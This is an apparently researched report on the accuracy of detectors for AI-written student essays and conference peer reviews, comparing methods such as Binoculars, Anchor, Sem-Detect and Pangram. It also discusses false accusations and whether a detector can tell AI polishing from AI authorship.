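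Hao then trained a separate detector for each model on 300 of that model's essays and 100 human ones. For testing, Hao set aside 100 essays from each model and the other 100 human essays, which were used to test every detector. Hao used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of each essay, along with the mean, median, minimum, maximum and percentiles of the perplexity of its sentences. Each detector was a gradient boosting machine, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and it learned to separate human from AI essays using only these numbers.

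Every detector had a high AUC on essays from the model it was trained on. Five of the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) were similar enough that a detector trained on any one of them worked on the others, with an AUC always above 0.8 and often above 0.9. The detector trained on o4-mini did fairly well on GPT-5 essays, and vice versa, but both did poorly on essays from the five older models. Detectors trained on those five generally did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5.

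Even within the group of five, a detector with an AUC of 0.8 would be of little use for accusing anyone.

A trained detector does worse on essays from a new model because it has learned only how human essays differ from the AI essays in its training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical sentence has a perplexity of 15 in GPT-4's essays and 40 in the students'. A decision tree might put its cut-off at 27 and treat everything above it alike. If the next model's sentences typically have a perplexity of 35, they get much the same score as the students' sentences, and the AUC drops towards 0.5. A tree trained with examples from the new model could have added a cut-off between 35 and 40.

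Companies change a model's training data and the feedback that shapes its style from one release to the next, and they have no reason to preserve the writing habits that detectors depend on. These habits can change abruptly, and they can differ between models of the same type. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appear in both of Hao's groups.

Hao also trained one detector, GPT-all, on essays from all the models, and it detected each model's essays very well. The newer essays therefore still differed measurably from the students', but the narrower detectors had lacked the examples to learn those differences. Hao recommends training on essays from every available model, and expects larger gaps between different companies' models than within OpenAI's family. This is sound advice, but it helps only after a model has been released. GPT-all was trained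 on essays from every model in its test, so its success is not evidence that it would detect essays from a new one.

Exam boards also have the advantage of knowing the questions in advance. At ETS, Hao and a colleague built a tool called GPTCollider that compares each candidate's essay with a pool of, for example, 200 AI essays on the same question and looks for overlapping passages. This should work best if models keep making the same points, and there is some evidence that they do. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,375 human essays with 1,000 AI essays on two argumentative topics, measuring how much each essay's central claims differed in meaning from those of other essays. The average difference was 0.170 for human essays and 0.037 for AI essays, although the AI essays were structured almost perfectly.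 A teacher who sets a new question every term has no such pool, and making one for every assignment would rarely be practical.

### When the students change

Hao's human essays all came from one exam. Thorat and Caines tested detectors on human-written essays by students unlike those in the training data, and their results are the most alarming in this literature.

The human student essays in the DACTYL dataset come from a sample of 100,000 on IvyPanda, a website that publishes example essays, and from all of ELLIPSE, a collection of some 6,500 essays that English learners wrote for American standardised exams. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, wrote the AI essays. IvyPanda does not supply the questions behind its essays, so GPT-4o-mini wrote a question to fit each sampled essay. The writing model then received the question, a grade level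 to keep it from writing something too good for a student, and a random human essay whose style it was to imitate.

A careful cheat might well give the model an example to imitate, but most earlier datasets left out essays produced this way. Existing detectors were noticeably worse at identifying essays that imitated English learners than the other essays. Pangram was the best overall of the nine detectors across the six kinds of writing, but Binoculars, the zero-shot method, did better on student essays.

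Thorat and Caines also trained detectors and chose two for a mock deployment. One was ModernBERT, a mid-sized transformer that had ranked best on DACTYL's ordinary essays. The other was DeBERTa, a larger transformer trained in a different way. They set the thresholds on DACTYL's essays, as a developer would have to, and then ran both detectors on essays from other sources. The 3,958 human essays came from DREsS, a collection that includes essays by English learners at a South Korean university. The 5,120 AI essays came from AIG-ASAP and included some that Peng and colleagues had altered to avoid detection.

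| Detector and threshold (0–100) | Human essays flagged, DACTYL | Human essays flagged, unfamiliar | AI essays flagged, DACTYL | AI essays flagged, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 50 | 0.09% | 91.41% | 94.33% | 85.72% |
| DeBERTa, 50 | 1.77% | 5.91% | 97.16% | 91.43% |
| DeBERTa, 70.48 | 0.99% | 2.98% | 96.22% | 88.98% |
| DeBERTa, 95.11 | 0.35% | 0.66% | 94.61% | 84.16% |

ModernBERT performed almost perfectly on familiar essays, but it flagged about 3,600 of the 3,958 unfamiliar human essays, a higher rate than for the unfamiliar AI essays. Its false positive rate was at least 91% at all five thresholds that Thorat and Caines tried. They suspect that it had learned superficial differences between the two halves of its training data. Nearly all the unfamiliar human essays seem to have shared some feature that led ModernBERT to flag them, possibly something as trivial as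 formatting, but the experiment did not identify it.

DeBERTa performed much better, but the threshold meant to flag 1% of honest students flagged 3%. Only the strictest setting kept the share of honest students flagged under 1%.

Thorat and Caines credit much of the difference to the way they trained DeBERTa. Ordinary training penalises a classifier separately for each essay it scores wrongly. Their method compares AI essays with human ones and penalises the classifier when a human essay scores too high by comparison. It gives the most weight to the highest-scoring human essays, whose writers a detector would falsely accuse. This method improved results on the unfamiliar essays for four of the five types of model they tried and worsened them for the fifth. Larger models did better with either training method, so size probably accounts for part of DeBERTa's advantage.

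These were research detectors, and a detector from a company that collects human writing from many sources should not fail as ModernBERT did. But a university cannot tell from a vendor's published accuracy how closely the vendor's test essays resemble those of its own students. It would have to run the detector on a sample of its own students' work from before ChatGPT.

### Real coursework

*Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026), a study in the journal *Computers and Education*, tested 13 commercial and open detectors on work closer to what universities mark. Its three datasets hold more than 280,000 authentic samples of student coursework, academic theses and engineering code. The detectors performed acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and code. They were also biased against science and engineering subjects, whose technical writing is formulaic. A mixture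 of edits let up to 88% of AI-generated content escape detection.

Detectors are generally less accurate on short texts and formulaic prose, and code leaves a writer even fewer choices of wording. This is awkward for teachers, because they set short coursework most often.

The study concludes that current detectors are inadequate for high-stakes assessment and should serve only as a reference. That seems fair for the typical detector, but it is less clear for the best ones because detectors differ so much. The nine detectors in the DACTYL comparison had average AUCs ranging from 0.75 to 0.96.

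Turnitin, the detector that many universities already have, did better in a much smaller test. *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan submitted 81 essays, some by students, some by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and some by both. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, but 81 essays are far too few to show that false accusations are rare. It did badly at estimating how much of a partly AI-written essay came from a model. Gehring and Paaßen (2025) found the same weakness in most detectors using a larger dataset, GEDE.

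### What the datasets leave out

The newest model named in these studies is GPT-5, from August 2025, and the COLING and DACTYL essays come from models of 2024 or earlier. Students in late 2026 use newer ones. Commercial vendors retrain their detectors and may well keep up, but Hao's results are a reason not to assume so. Generating essays, testing detectors and publishing an independent study takes months, and by then students are using newer models.

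Most of the human essays answer general questions that require no reading, such as whether people should take risks or spend money on experiences. AIG-ASAP also includes stories and essays about a source text, and the best detector's accuracy on its ChatGPT essays varied little by type, from 92.7% for argumentative essays to 95.1% for source-based ones. But none of the essay collections from AIDE to DACTYL was designed to test case studies, close readings of a poem or history papers with footnotes, and the poor results on science coursework suggest that accuracy on opinion essays can't be assumed to hold in other subjects.

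The prompts are also simpler than those a determined student would use. Most datasets give the model a question, a length and perhaps a persona. A student can also supply the lecture notes, the set reading, the marking criteria and several of their own earlier essays, then ask for changes over an hour of conversation. DACTYL goes part of the way by giving the model a single example essay. An essay written with all this material would contain details that the question alone could not produce. How much harder this makes detection is an open question, so detection rates are least certain for the students who put the most effort into cheating.

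Detectors have had very little testing on essays in languages other than English. Every essay dataset whose languages these studies describe is in English, except for the Arabic half of the COLING challenge. Chowdhury and colleagues say the main limitation of their dataset is its small size, especially in Arabic.

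## How well are fully AI-written peer reviews detected?

When the threshold is strict enough to protect honest reviewers, free detectors that use only the review's text miss most of the reviews that some leading models write. Researchers have caught more by asking a language model to review the same paper, then checking how closely the suspect review resembles the result. At a false positive rate of about 0.1%, the two best-known detectors of this kind found roughly 60% and 76% of AI-written reviews in their developers' main tests. They did much worse on some models and some ways of writing reviews that the developers had not prepared for.

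### Eighteen open detectors

In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from the public review records of ICLR and NeurIPS from 2016 to 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all released in 2024, reviewed the same papers. Each model received the paper, the conference's guidelines and review form for that year, and a human reviewer's verdict, which its own review had to support.

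According to the paper's breakdown, the dataset contains 788,984 reviews, half written by humans and half (394,492) by AI models. The abstract gives the total as the number of AI-written reviews. Many of the human reviews are repeats, because the matching human reviews are copied for each model. Without the repeats, there are about 143,000 human reviews, which is still enough to measure very low false positive rates. The main test includes about 20,000 human reviews from before ChatGPT, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 20 flagged reviews.

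Yu and colleagues tested 18 open detectors on this material. They set each detector's threshold on a separate set of ICLR reviews, aiming to flag 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the human ones, then tested it on new reviews from both conferences. At the 0.1% target, the zero-shot detector Binoculars did best, but it found only 17.1% of the GPT-4o reviews and flagged 0.2% of the human ones. The runner-up, a trained classifier called MAGE, found 2.3%. At the 1% target, Binoculars found 45.2%, but 12 of the 18 detectors found fewer than 1%, so flagging 1% of reviews at random would have worked about as well. The first version of the study, *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2024), also included a commercial detector, Originality, which found 58.6% of GPT-4o reviews at a false positive rate of 5%.

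In *Gen-Review*, Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) got a far better result from Binoculars on the same conference and the same family of models. To imitate a well-meaning reviewer who has run out of time, they sent the papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2025 to ChatPDF, a free service for asking questions about a PDF, which ran on GPT-4o models. They requested a neutral, a positive and a negative review of each paper, which gave them 81,850 reviews. Binoculars flagged every one. It also flagged six of the roughly 35,000 human reviews from the 2018 to 2022 conferences, a false positive rate of about 0.02%.

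It isn't clear why the two results differ so much. Demetrio and colleagues' prompt asked for a fixed structure, a main review of 800 to 1,000 words, and comments on qualities such as novelty and clarity, which may have produced long, formulaic text. But Binoculars' detection rate hardly changed when Yu and colleagues varied their own prompt. They had GPT-4o write 1,921 reviews as different kinds of reviewer, such as "nitpicky" or "innovative", and at the strictest threshold Binoculars detected 7.8% of them, against 7.6% with the original prompt. Settings may also explain the difference, since Yu and colleagues ran the open detectors with a toolkit's defaults and concede that the choice of underlying model may matter. Their GPT-4o reviews also seem unusually hard for Binoculars to detect. It had an AUC of 0.965 on those from ICLR 2022, and above 0.99 on reviews from three systems that generate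 a review in several steps or with several agents.

### Detectors trained on reviews

One way to improve on general detectors is to train on reviews. Kumar, Sahu and colleagues (2024) did this in *'Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?'* with a simple method based on adjectives. For each adjective, they calculated the share of AI-written reviews that contain it and the share of human-written reviews that do. To score a new review, their program adds up the AI shares of its adjectives, then the human shares, and passes the two sums to a small neural network. Suppose "comprehensive" appears in 60% of AI reviews and 10% of human ones, and "unclear" appears in 10% of AI reviews and 40% of human ones. A review with only those two adjectives would have an AI sum of 0.70 and a human sum of 0.50.

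This method found over 99% of GPT-4's reviews of papers from ICLR and NeurIPS 2022, with almost no false positives. It was also easy to defeat, finding only 11% of the ICLR reviews and 6% of the NeurIPS ones after Kumar and colleagues replaced the 100 most typical adjectives with synonyms. It did worse on newer models even with no words replaced. When Duarte and colleagues tested it on reviews by models from 2025, it found 36.9% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

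A neural classifier trained on whole reviews depends on its examples in the same way. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on reviews from one model at a time and tested each version on reviews from all three commercial models. The table shows the share of AI-written reviews each version detected at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, although the actual rates were between 0.3% and 0.5%.

| Trained on reviews by | GPT-4o reviews found | Gemini reviews found | Claude reviews found |
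|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.5% | 44.9% |
| Gemini | 99.9% | 100% | 41.7% |
| Claude | 95.9% | 2.7% | 100% |

Each classifier was perfect on reviews from the model it was trained on, much as Hao's essay detectors were nearly perfect on theirs. Performance on other models' reviews was unpredictable. The classifier trained on Claude's reviews worked well on GPT-4o's but was almost useless on Gemini's.

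### Comparing a review with an AI review of the same paper

A chatbot has less freedom when reviewing a paper than when answering an essay question, because the paper largely determines what the review can discuss. If models tend to notice the same things in a paper, two AI-written reviews of it should resemble each other. Yu and colleagues used this idea to build a four-step detector called Anchor.

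1. A language model receives the paper and a short, generic request for a conference-style review. Its answer is the reference review.
2. An embedding model converts the reference review and the suspect review into embeddings.
3. The program calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance.
4. If the similarity is above a threshold, the program flags the suspect review.

Someone checking a review doesn't know which model, if any, wrote it, so Yu and colleagues generate three reference reviews of each paper, from GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. They flag the suspect review if its similarity to any of the three is above a threshold. In a made-up example with a threshold of 0.85 and similarities of 0.79, 0.88 and 0.81, Anchor would flag the review because of the second similarity.

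The next table compares Anchor with Binoculars, again by the share of AI-written reviews found at each target false positive rate.

| Model that wrote the reviews | Binoculars, 0.1% | Anchor, 0.1% | Binoculars, 1% | Anchor, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 63.5% | 45.2% | 88.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 59.6% | 77.0% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.5% | 59.7% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 99.4% | 72.5% | 99.9% | 92.1% |
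| Llama 3.1 | 98.4% | 13.6% | 99.2% | 36.8% |

Anchor is much better than Binoculars on GPT-4o, about equal on Gemini and far worse on Llama. The first three rows are the most favourable case for Anchor, because the models that wrote those reviews also wrote its references. Llama wrote no references, and Yu and colleagues suspect that its reviews are no more similar to the three commercial models' reviews than human reviews are. Binoculars and Anchor fail on different models, so a conference could run both, but it would then get the false positives of both.

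Anchor's detection rate also depends on the embedding model, which was one of OpenAI's for the figures above. When Yu and colleagues substituted an embedding model from Jina AI, Anchor found 50.5% of the GPT-4o reviews at the strictest target, 29.7% of the Gemini reviews and 22.0% of the Claude reviews. With another, based on Mistral, it found about 26% of each. They describe these results as still comparable to those of Binoculars. That is fair for GPT-4o, but Binoculars found around twice as many of the Gemini and Claude reviews. Changing the prompt lowered Anchor's detection rate only slightly. It found 83.4% of the reviews written as "nitpicky" and other characters, compared with 86.9% for the original prompt on papers from the same year. All these results are for reviews written entirely by a language model. Comparison with a reference review is less reliable when the model has reworked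 a person's own points.

To make a reference review for this method, the organisers must give an unpublished paper to a language model, which many conferences forbid their reviewers to do. Kumar and colleagues, whose second detector also compared a suspect review with a regenerated one, point out that organisers can avoid this problem by running an open model on their own computers.

### Comparing claim by claim

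Anchor represents a whole review as one embedding, so the summary of the paper counts along with the criticism. Reviewers all summarise the same paper, so similar summaries are weak evidence of who wrote them. Sem-Detect (Duarte et al., ICML 2026) compares individual claims instead.

Sem-Detect first uses a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to split the suspect review into claims and sort them into five categories. It keeps the evaluations, the suggestions and the questions to the paper's authors. It drops restatements of the paper's content and general remarks, such as whether the paper suits the conference. It then processes three AI-written reviews of the same paper in the same way and searches them for the closest match to each of the suspect review's claims. The AI-written reviews must give the paper the same score as the suspect review, because a review that recommends rejection will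 list faults that a favourable one leaves out.

For a claim cᵢ in the suspect review, the best match is

sᵢ = max cos(φ(cᵢ), φ(c))

Here φ converts a claim into an embedding, and the maximum is taken over every claim c in the three reference reviews. The classifier relies most on the average of sᵢ over all the claims in a review. If a review has three claims with best matches of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.50, the average is 0.70. In Duarte and colleagues' data the median was about 0.73 for AI-written reviews and 0.64 for human ones, so this review would be hard to classify. A second feature is the share of claims with a best match above 0.8, which here is one in three. A third is the average similarity of the matches above 0.8.

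Duarte and colleagues give an example from ICLR 2021. One objection in DeepSeek-V3.1's review of a reinforcement-learning paper was that the method's input would grow with the number of parameters, which could make it unsuitable for large systems. A reference review by Gemini 2.5 Pro contained the same objection. Other claims matched points in the Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 reviews, and the average best match was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for human reviews of the same paper. No single reference covered everything in the DeepSeek review, which is a good reason to use several.

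The medians are too close to classify many reviews by their claims alone, so Sem-Detect adds four textual features: perplexity, entropy, the Fast-DetectGPT score, and the share of words that are among a language model's 200 most likely choices. A classifier built from decision trees combines these with five claim features: the three similarity measures, the number of claims, and how much the claims differ from one another. In a harder version of the task that also included AI-polished reviews, the macro-F1 was 0.59 with the claim features alone, 0.76 with the textual features alone, and 0.84 with both. Including polished reviews favours the textual features, because polishing changes a review's wording but should not change its claims.

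Duarte and colleagues trained and tested Sem-Detect on 3,065 human reviews and 6,768 AI-written reviews of 800 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS 2021 and 2022. Four models from 2025 wrote the AI reviews. The table compares Sem-Detect with other detectors on purely human and purely AI-written reviews.

| Detector | AUC | AI reviews found at 0.1% false positives | AI reviews found at 1% false positives |
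|---|---|---|---|
| Sem-Detect | 0.999 | 76.0% | 97.3% |
| EditLens | 0.998 | 60.6% | 95.6% |
| Anchor | 0.979 | 54.1% | 71.3% |
| Word frequency | 0.926 | 36.9% | 55.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.751 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

The 25.5% improvement reported in the paper's abstract, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, is relative (76.0 divided by 60.6). The absolute gain is about 15 percentage points. On ICML's programme page, Duarte and colleagues claim a 36.5% improvement over the strongest earlier detector at a false positive rate of 1%. That figure matches the comparison with Anchor, but EditLens, which uses only the text, was already at 95.6%, so the gain over it was less than two percentage points.

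Even the 15-point lead is uncertain. Duarte and colleagues tested on a fifth of their data, which included about 600 human reviews. One false flag among 600 is a rate of 0.17%, so a rate of 0.1% allows no false flags, and the threshold depends on the few human reviews that look most like AI. Duarte and colleagues also resampled the test set and found an uncertainty of 11 points for Sem-Detect and 16 for EditLens. Sem-Detect is probably better at very strict thresholds, but measuring by how much would take a test with as many human reviews as Yu and colleagues had.

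### How AI reviews differ from human ones

Yu and colleagues read 32 reviews of five ICLR 2021 papers, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, to see how the two kinds differ. The human reviewers usually mentioned particular tables, sections or results. They often named missing references, or questioned a paper's novelty by comparing it with a specific earlier paper. None of the GPT-4o reviews cited any particular prior work. One complained that a method's novelty was "not strong enough relative to prior work" without elaborating. Most of the GPT-4o reviews also contained stock criticisms, such as asking for more datasets without suggesting any.

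A larger check confirmed only part of this. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for the same faults in 500 AI-written reviews. Of the reviews that Anchor flagged, over 99% lacked references to prior work, but only 26% lacked specific details from the paper and 22% were overly generic. The check didn't cover human reviews, so it doesn't show how many human reviewers also cite no prior work. The faults also didn't predict which reviews Anchor would catch. When Yu and colleagues told the models to refer to specific tables and equations, discuss related work and avoid boilerplate, Anchor's AUC went from 0.995 to 0.997 and that of Binoculars from 0.982 to 0.977. So a reviewer can't evade these detectors just by asking for a more specific review.

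AI reviews also tend to make more points, averaging 32 claims in Duarte and colleagues' data, compared with 23 for human reviews. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, found that models wrote longer and more complex reviews than people but often missed specific weaknesses that the human reviewers had noted. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), another benchmark for AI-written reviews, cites earlier studies that found such reviews superficial, with few actionable suggestions.

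Even when Yu and colleagues fixed the overall recommendation in the prompt, the models gave higher scores than the matching human reviewers for soundness, presentation and contribution, and reported more confidence. The effect is much stronger when the prompt doesn't fix the recommendation. In Gen-Review, only 35 of some 27,000 reviews from the neutral prompt rated a paper just below ICLR's acceptance threshold. Nearly all the others rated it above, and the most common rating was 8 out of 10, a clear accept. Żurawicki and colleagues also found that AI ratings were too positive, and that they varied less. But a high score is weak evidence that any one review was AI-written, because many people like the papers they review, and a reviewer who wants a rejection can ask the model for one. Gen-Review's negative prompt, which differed from the neutral one by a single repeated word, always produced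 a rating in the rejection range.

Duarte and colleagues found fewer factual errors in AI-written reviews than in human ones. They checked reviews of 30 ICLR 2021 papers for statements that plainly contradicted the paper, such as a claim that it lacked an experiment it reported. Human reviews contained 0.32 such errors on average, and AI-written reviews contained between 0.03 and 0.17, depending on the model. The sample was small, and a language model judged the errors, though the researchers' manual checks mostly agreed with it. They suggest that AI reviews contain fewer errors because they engage with the paper more superficially and so make fewer specific claims. If so, a false statement in a review is not a sign that a chatbot wrote it.

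### Newer models and other fields

As new language models appear, a detector that uses reference reviews could go out of date because its references are old or because newer models write the reviews it has to judge. Duarte and colleagues tested these separately. When they generated the references with three models not used in training (Mistral Large 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b), Sem-Detect still labelled 92% of AI-written reviews correctly. When those models wrote the suspect reviews instead, the share fell from 91% to 67%, and to 65% when the prompts were also unfamiliar. Old references therefore seem to matter less than a classifier that wasn't trained on the writer's model. They are also easier to replace, since anyone can generate new ones.

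On the unfamiliar models, Sem-Detect's mistakes were mostly missed reviews rather than false accusations. It was right about 97% of the reviews it labelled AI-written, and it put most of the doubtful reviews in its AI-polished category. Training it on two more families of models raised the share of AI-written reviews it caught under new models and prompts from 65% to 73%, but the share of its accusations that were correct fell from 96% to 88%. Duarte and colleagues kept the original version because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed review.

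Nearly all this evidence comes from machine learning, where ICLR and NeurIPS publish their reviews. Duarte and colleagues also tested Sem-Detect, without retraining it, on reviews of about 100 papers from MIDL 2022, a medical imaging conference, and it did as well as before or slightly better. But most MIDL papers are also about deep learning, so this test didn't go far beyond machine learning.

*PeerReveal* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) tested detectors on 5,430 reviews from machine learning, the journal *Nature Communications*, and the psychology and social science sections of *PeerJ*. To make detection harder, Li and colleagues searched automatically for sets of reviewing instructions that produced good reviews which existing detectors tended to miss. At a false positive rate of 1%, Sem-Detect found 27% of the AI-written reviews and Anchor found 26%, even though Anchor had up-to-date references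 from GPT-5.5. Binoculars found none. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a third of the reviews were human reviews that a model had rewritten, and flagging one of those counted as a false positive.

Their own detector, PeerReveal, learns from the individual matches between claims, whereas Sem-Detect uses only averages and other summaries. PeerReveal is also trained partly on reviews generated to be difficult. It detected 61% of fully AI-written reviews overall, but 78% in machine learning and only about 50% in each of the other two fields. Reviewers in different disciplines write differently, so a detector that has learned the patterns of normal ICLR reviews may not recognize normal psychology reviews.

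Li and colleagues also tested detectors on 35 reviews from two public services that review papers automatically, neither of which they had used to build the detectors. PeerReveal labelled all 35 as AI-written. Sem-Detect, trained on the same three fields but without the difficult examples, detected 14 of the 25 from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and none of the 10 from Google's Deep Review. Thirty-five reviews are too few to give a reliable rate, but reviewers in 2026 can use services like these instead of a chatbot, and the larger benchmarks include no reviews from either one.

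## Can a detector tell AI polishing from AI authorship?

Detectors can usually tell AI polishing from AI authorship, but not reliably enough to justify punishing anyone on the label alone. Pangram and GPTZero label about 3% of AI-polished peer reviews "AI". Researchers have tried to lower that rate with detectors that judge a review's ideas instead of its wording, but so far the results are about the same. The evidence on student essays is older and less favourable.

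### Polished reviews that look AI-written

Saha and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers at each level of AI help. They started with 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with one prompt for each level, to generate an easier set of 18,122 AI-written, expanded and polished reviews. For a harder set, they used five other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with at least four prompts for each level, to generate 26,535 reviews of 158 of the papers. They also included 2,000 humanised reviews, for a total of 50,156 reviews.

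The table shows the share of reviews each detector flagged in the harder set and among the human reviews. For Pangram and GPTZero, only the label "AI" counts as a flag, not "Mixed", which gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt.

| Detector | AI-written, basic prompt | AI-written, prompt with reviewing tips | Expanded from notes | AI-polished | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 97.0% | 99.3% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
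| GPTZero | 96.0% | 95.8% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 40.9% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Overall, Pangram found 98.3% of the AI-written reviews and GPTZero found 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the human reviews, so all its false positives were polished reviews. LogLikelihood and Binoculars rarely flagged a polished review, but they missed most of the AI-written ones.

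One reviewer wrote "The results is quite surprising, and analysis is quite thorough." A model polished this to "The findings are quite surprising, and the analysis is comprehensive." The opinion is the same, but much of the wording changed, and Pangram examines only the wording. It labelled the original review "Human" and the polished one "AI". Saha and colleagues checked the flagged reviews by hand and confirmed that the models had added no technical content.

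The risk that a polished review will be labelled "AI" depends heavily on which model polished it. Pangram gave that label to 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen 3. GPTZero's rates for the same models were 1.3%, 2.9% and 9.2%. Reviewers can't know this when they choose a chatbot, and rules that allow polishing don't distinguish between models.

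Lighter tools seem less likely to get human writing labelled as AI. Saha and colleagues accepted all of Grammarly's suggestions on 100 human-written reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 of the results "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". Translation is riskier. Saha and colleagues had no peer reviews in other languages, so they translated English ones into German, Chinese or Japanese with one program and back into English with another. Pangram labelled between about 1% and at least 4.5% of these "AI", depending on the language and the order of the programs. This test only roughly approximates a reviewer who drafts in Chinese, because each text was translated twice instead of once.

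The "Mixed" label does not solve the problem. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human" and about 22% "Mixed", while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% "Human" and about 86% "Mixed". The two companies evidently draw the line between "Human" and "Mixed" very differently. Neither reserves "Mixed" for texts to which a person and a model both contributed substance. Of the reviews that a model had expanded from a person's notes, Pangram labelled 92.6% "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed".

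### When a model does more than polish

Some prompts that ask only for polishing lead a model to add new opinions. Saha and colleagues identified three causes. The reviewer may attach the paper, which gives the model material for new comments. The prompt may not say that the technical content must stay the same. Or it may set a word limit longer than the draft, which models tend to try to reach.

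To measure the effect, the researchers polished reviews with prompts that had all three safeguards, then removed the safeguards one at a time. Gemini judged whether each polished review contained technical information that was not in the original, ignoring the summary of the paper. Its answers matched the agreed judgement of two of the researchers on 88% of 50 pairs. Pangram labelled more reviews "AI" when the prompts added more new content, and it labelled around 20% "AI" when the prompts lacked the safeguards.

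In one example's excerpt from the human review, the reviewer praises some results, asks how the system was trained and suggests an application. The excerpt from the polished version also includes a request for more detailed ablation studies (experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes), a question about a design choice and criticism of the notation.

Such a reviewer may have meant to follow the rules, but the review contains criticisms that no person made. It breaks a rule that allows only polishing, and a detector would be correct, in a sense, to flag it, though the flag would not show what the reviewer intended. Saha and colleagues advise reviewers to tell the model not to add content and to check the result before submitting it.

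The 3% rate applies to careful polishing. Saha and colleagues used these safeguards in the main test and discarded any polished review more than 1.25 times as long as the original. Real reviewers probably take fewer precautions, so a larger share of the reviews they think they only polished would be labeled "AI".

### Why a polishing-only rule is hard to enforce

A conference that allows AI polishing and relies on a detector must decide which labels count as violations. If just "AI" counts, it wrongly accuses about 3% of the reviewers who only polished their reviews. If "Mixed" also counts, it would wrongly accuse about a quarter of them using Pangram and nearly nine in ten using GPTZero. Saha and colleagues conclude that such rules are "not currently enforceable".

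They calculate that a false positive rate of 3% would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations at the scale of NeurIPS 2025. This is an upper figure because it applies the rate for polished reviews to every review. If a third of reviewers polished with AI and the rest wrote unaided, Pangram would wrongly accuse about 750, which is still more than any conference could defend.

Under a full ban on AI, the detectors' main error would be missing violations. Polished reviews would break the rules, and Pangram would miss 74.7% of them even if the conference punished "Mixed" as well as "AI". But it would wrongly flag very few reviewers who had written without AI. Missing a reviewer who used a chatbot to fix grammar is less serious than accusing one who followed the rules, so a ban is easier to enforce fairly than a policy that allows polishing. Saha and colleagues don't conclude that a ban is better. It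 would deny reviewers useful help when submissions are growing quickly, and it would mostly catch careless offenders.

Their argument is strongest against penalties that follow automatically from a detector's label, and weaker if organisers use the label only to choose which reviews to examine. ICLR requires reviewers who use AI to submit their own original assessment as well, which organisers could compare with the final text to see whether the model had changed the substance.

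Saha and colleagues also gave the free detectors the abstract, introduction and conclusion of the paper under review, so that a review's technical terms would no longer look improbable. Fast-DetectGPT then found a few more of the AI-written reviews (75.3% instead of 72.1% with basic prompts). But the paper also makes polished human reviews more predictable, and the detector flagged 9.5% of them instead of 4.6%.

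### Judging the ideas instead of the wording

A detector that could recognise whose opinions a review contains would not be misled by polishing that changes only the words. Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, in *PeerPrism* (2026), tested whether existing detectors respond to the source of the ideas or the source of the words. They had six models rework 674 human reviews of 160 ICLR and NeurIPS papers in four ways, and recorded separately who supplied the ideas and who supplied the text. The dataset contains 20,690 reviews, including 3,840 written entirely by AI.

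The next table shows the share of each group that Fast-DetectGPT and Anchor labelled AI. Fast-DetectGPT uses only a review's wording, while Anchor measures how similar the review is to an AI review of the same paper.

| Type of review | Source of ideas | Source of wording | Fast-DetectGPT | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Human | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| Rewritten by a model | Human | AI | 62.8% | 1.2% |
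| Reduced to its main ideas, then written afresh | Human | AI | 90.7% | 3.7% |
| Expanded by a model with access to the paper | Mixed | AI | 74.0% | 18.1% |
| Combined with points from four AI reviews | Mixed | AI | 81.3% | 41.2% |
| AI-written | AI | AI | 89.3% | 88.9% |

(The paper's prose gives a figure of 25.8% for Fast-DetectGPT on rewritten reviews, but in its full breakdown of results that figure belongs to an older detector, DetectGPT.)

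Fast-DetectGPT and Anchor are almost equally good at detecting fully AI-written reviews. When the ideas are human and the wording is AI, Fast-DetectGPT labels most reviews AI, while Anchor labels hardly any. The share that Anchor labels AI rises as models contribute more of the ideas, which is what a conference that allows AI only for polishing would want. A test with only human and fully AI-written reviews would have missed this difference.

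Measurements of the reviews help explain why. Sadeghian and colleagues found that the rewritten reviews had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to their human originals, compared with 0.83 between two human reviews of the same paper. The models therefore kept most of the meaning, but they changed the voice much more. "I", "we" and similar words appeared an average of 5.0 times in human reviews, 1.9 times in rewritten ones and 0.4 times in AI-written ones.

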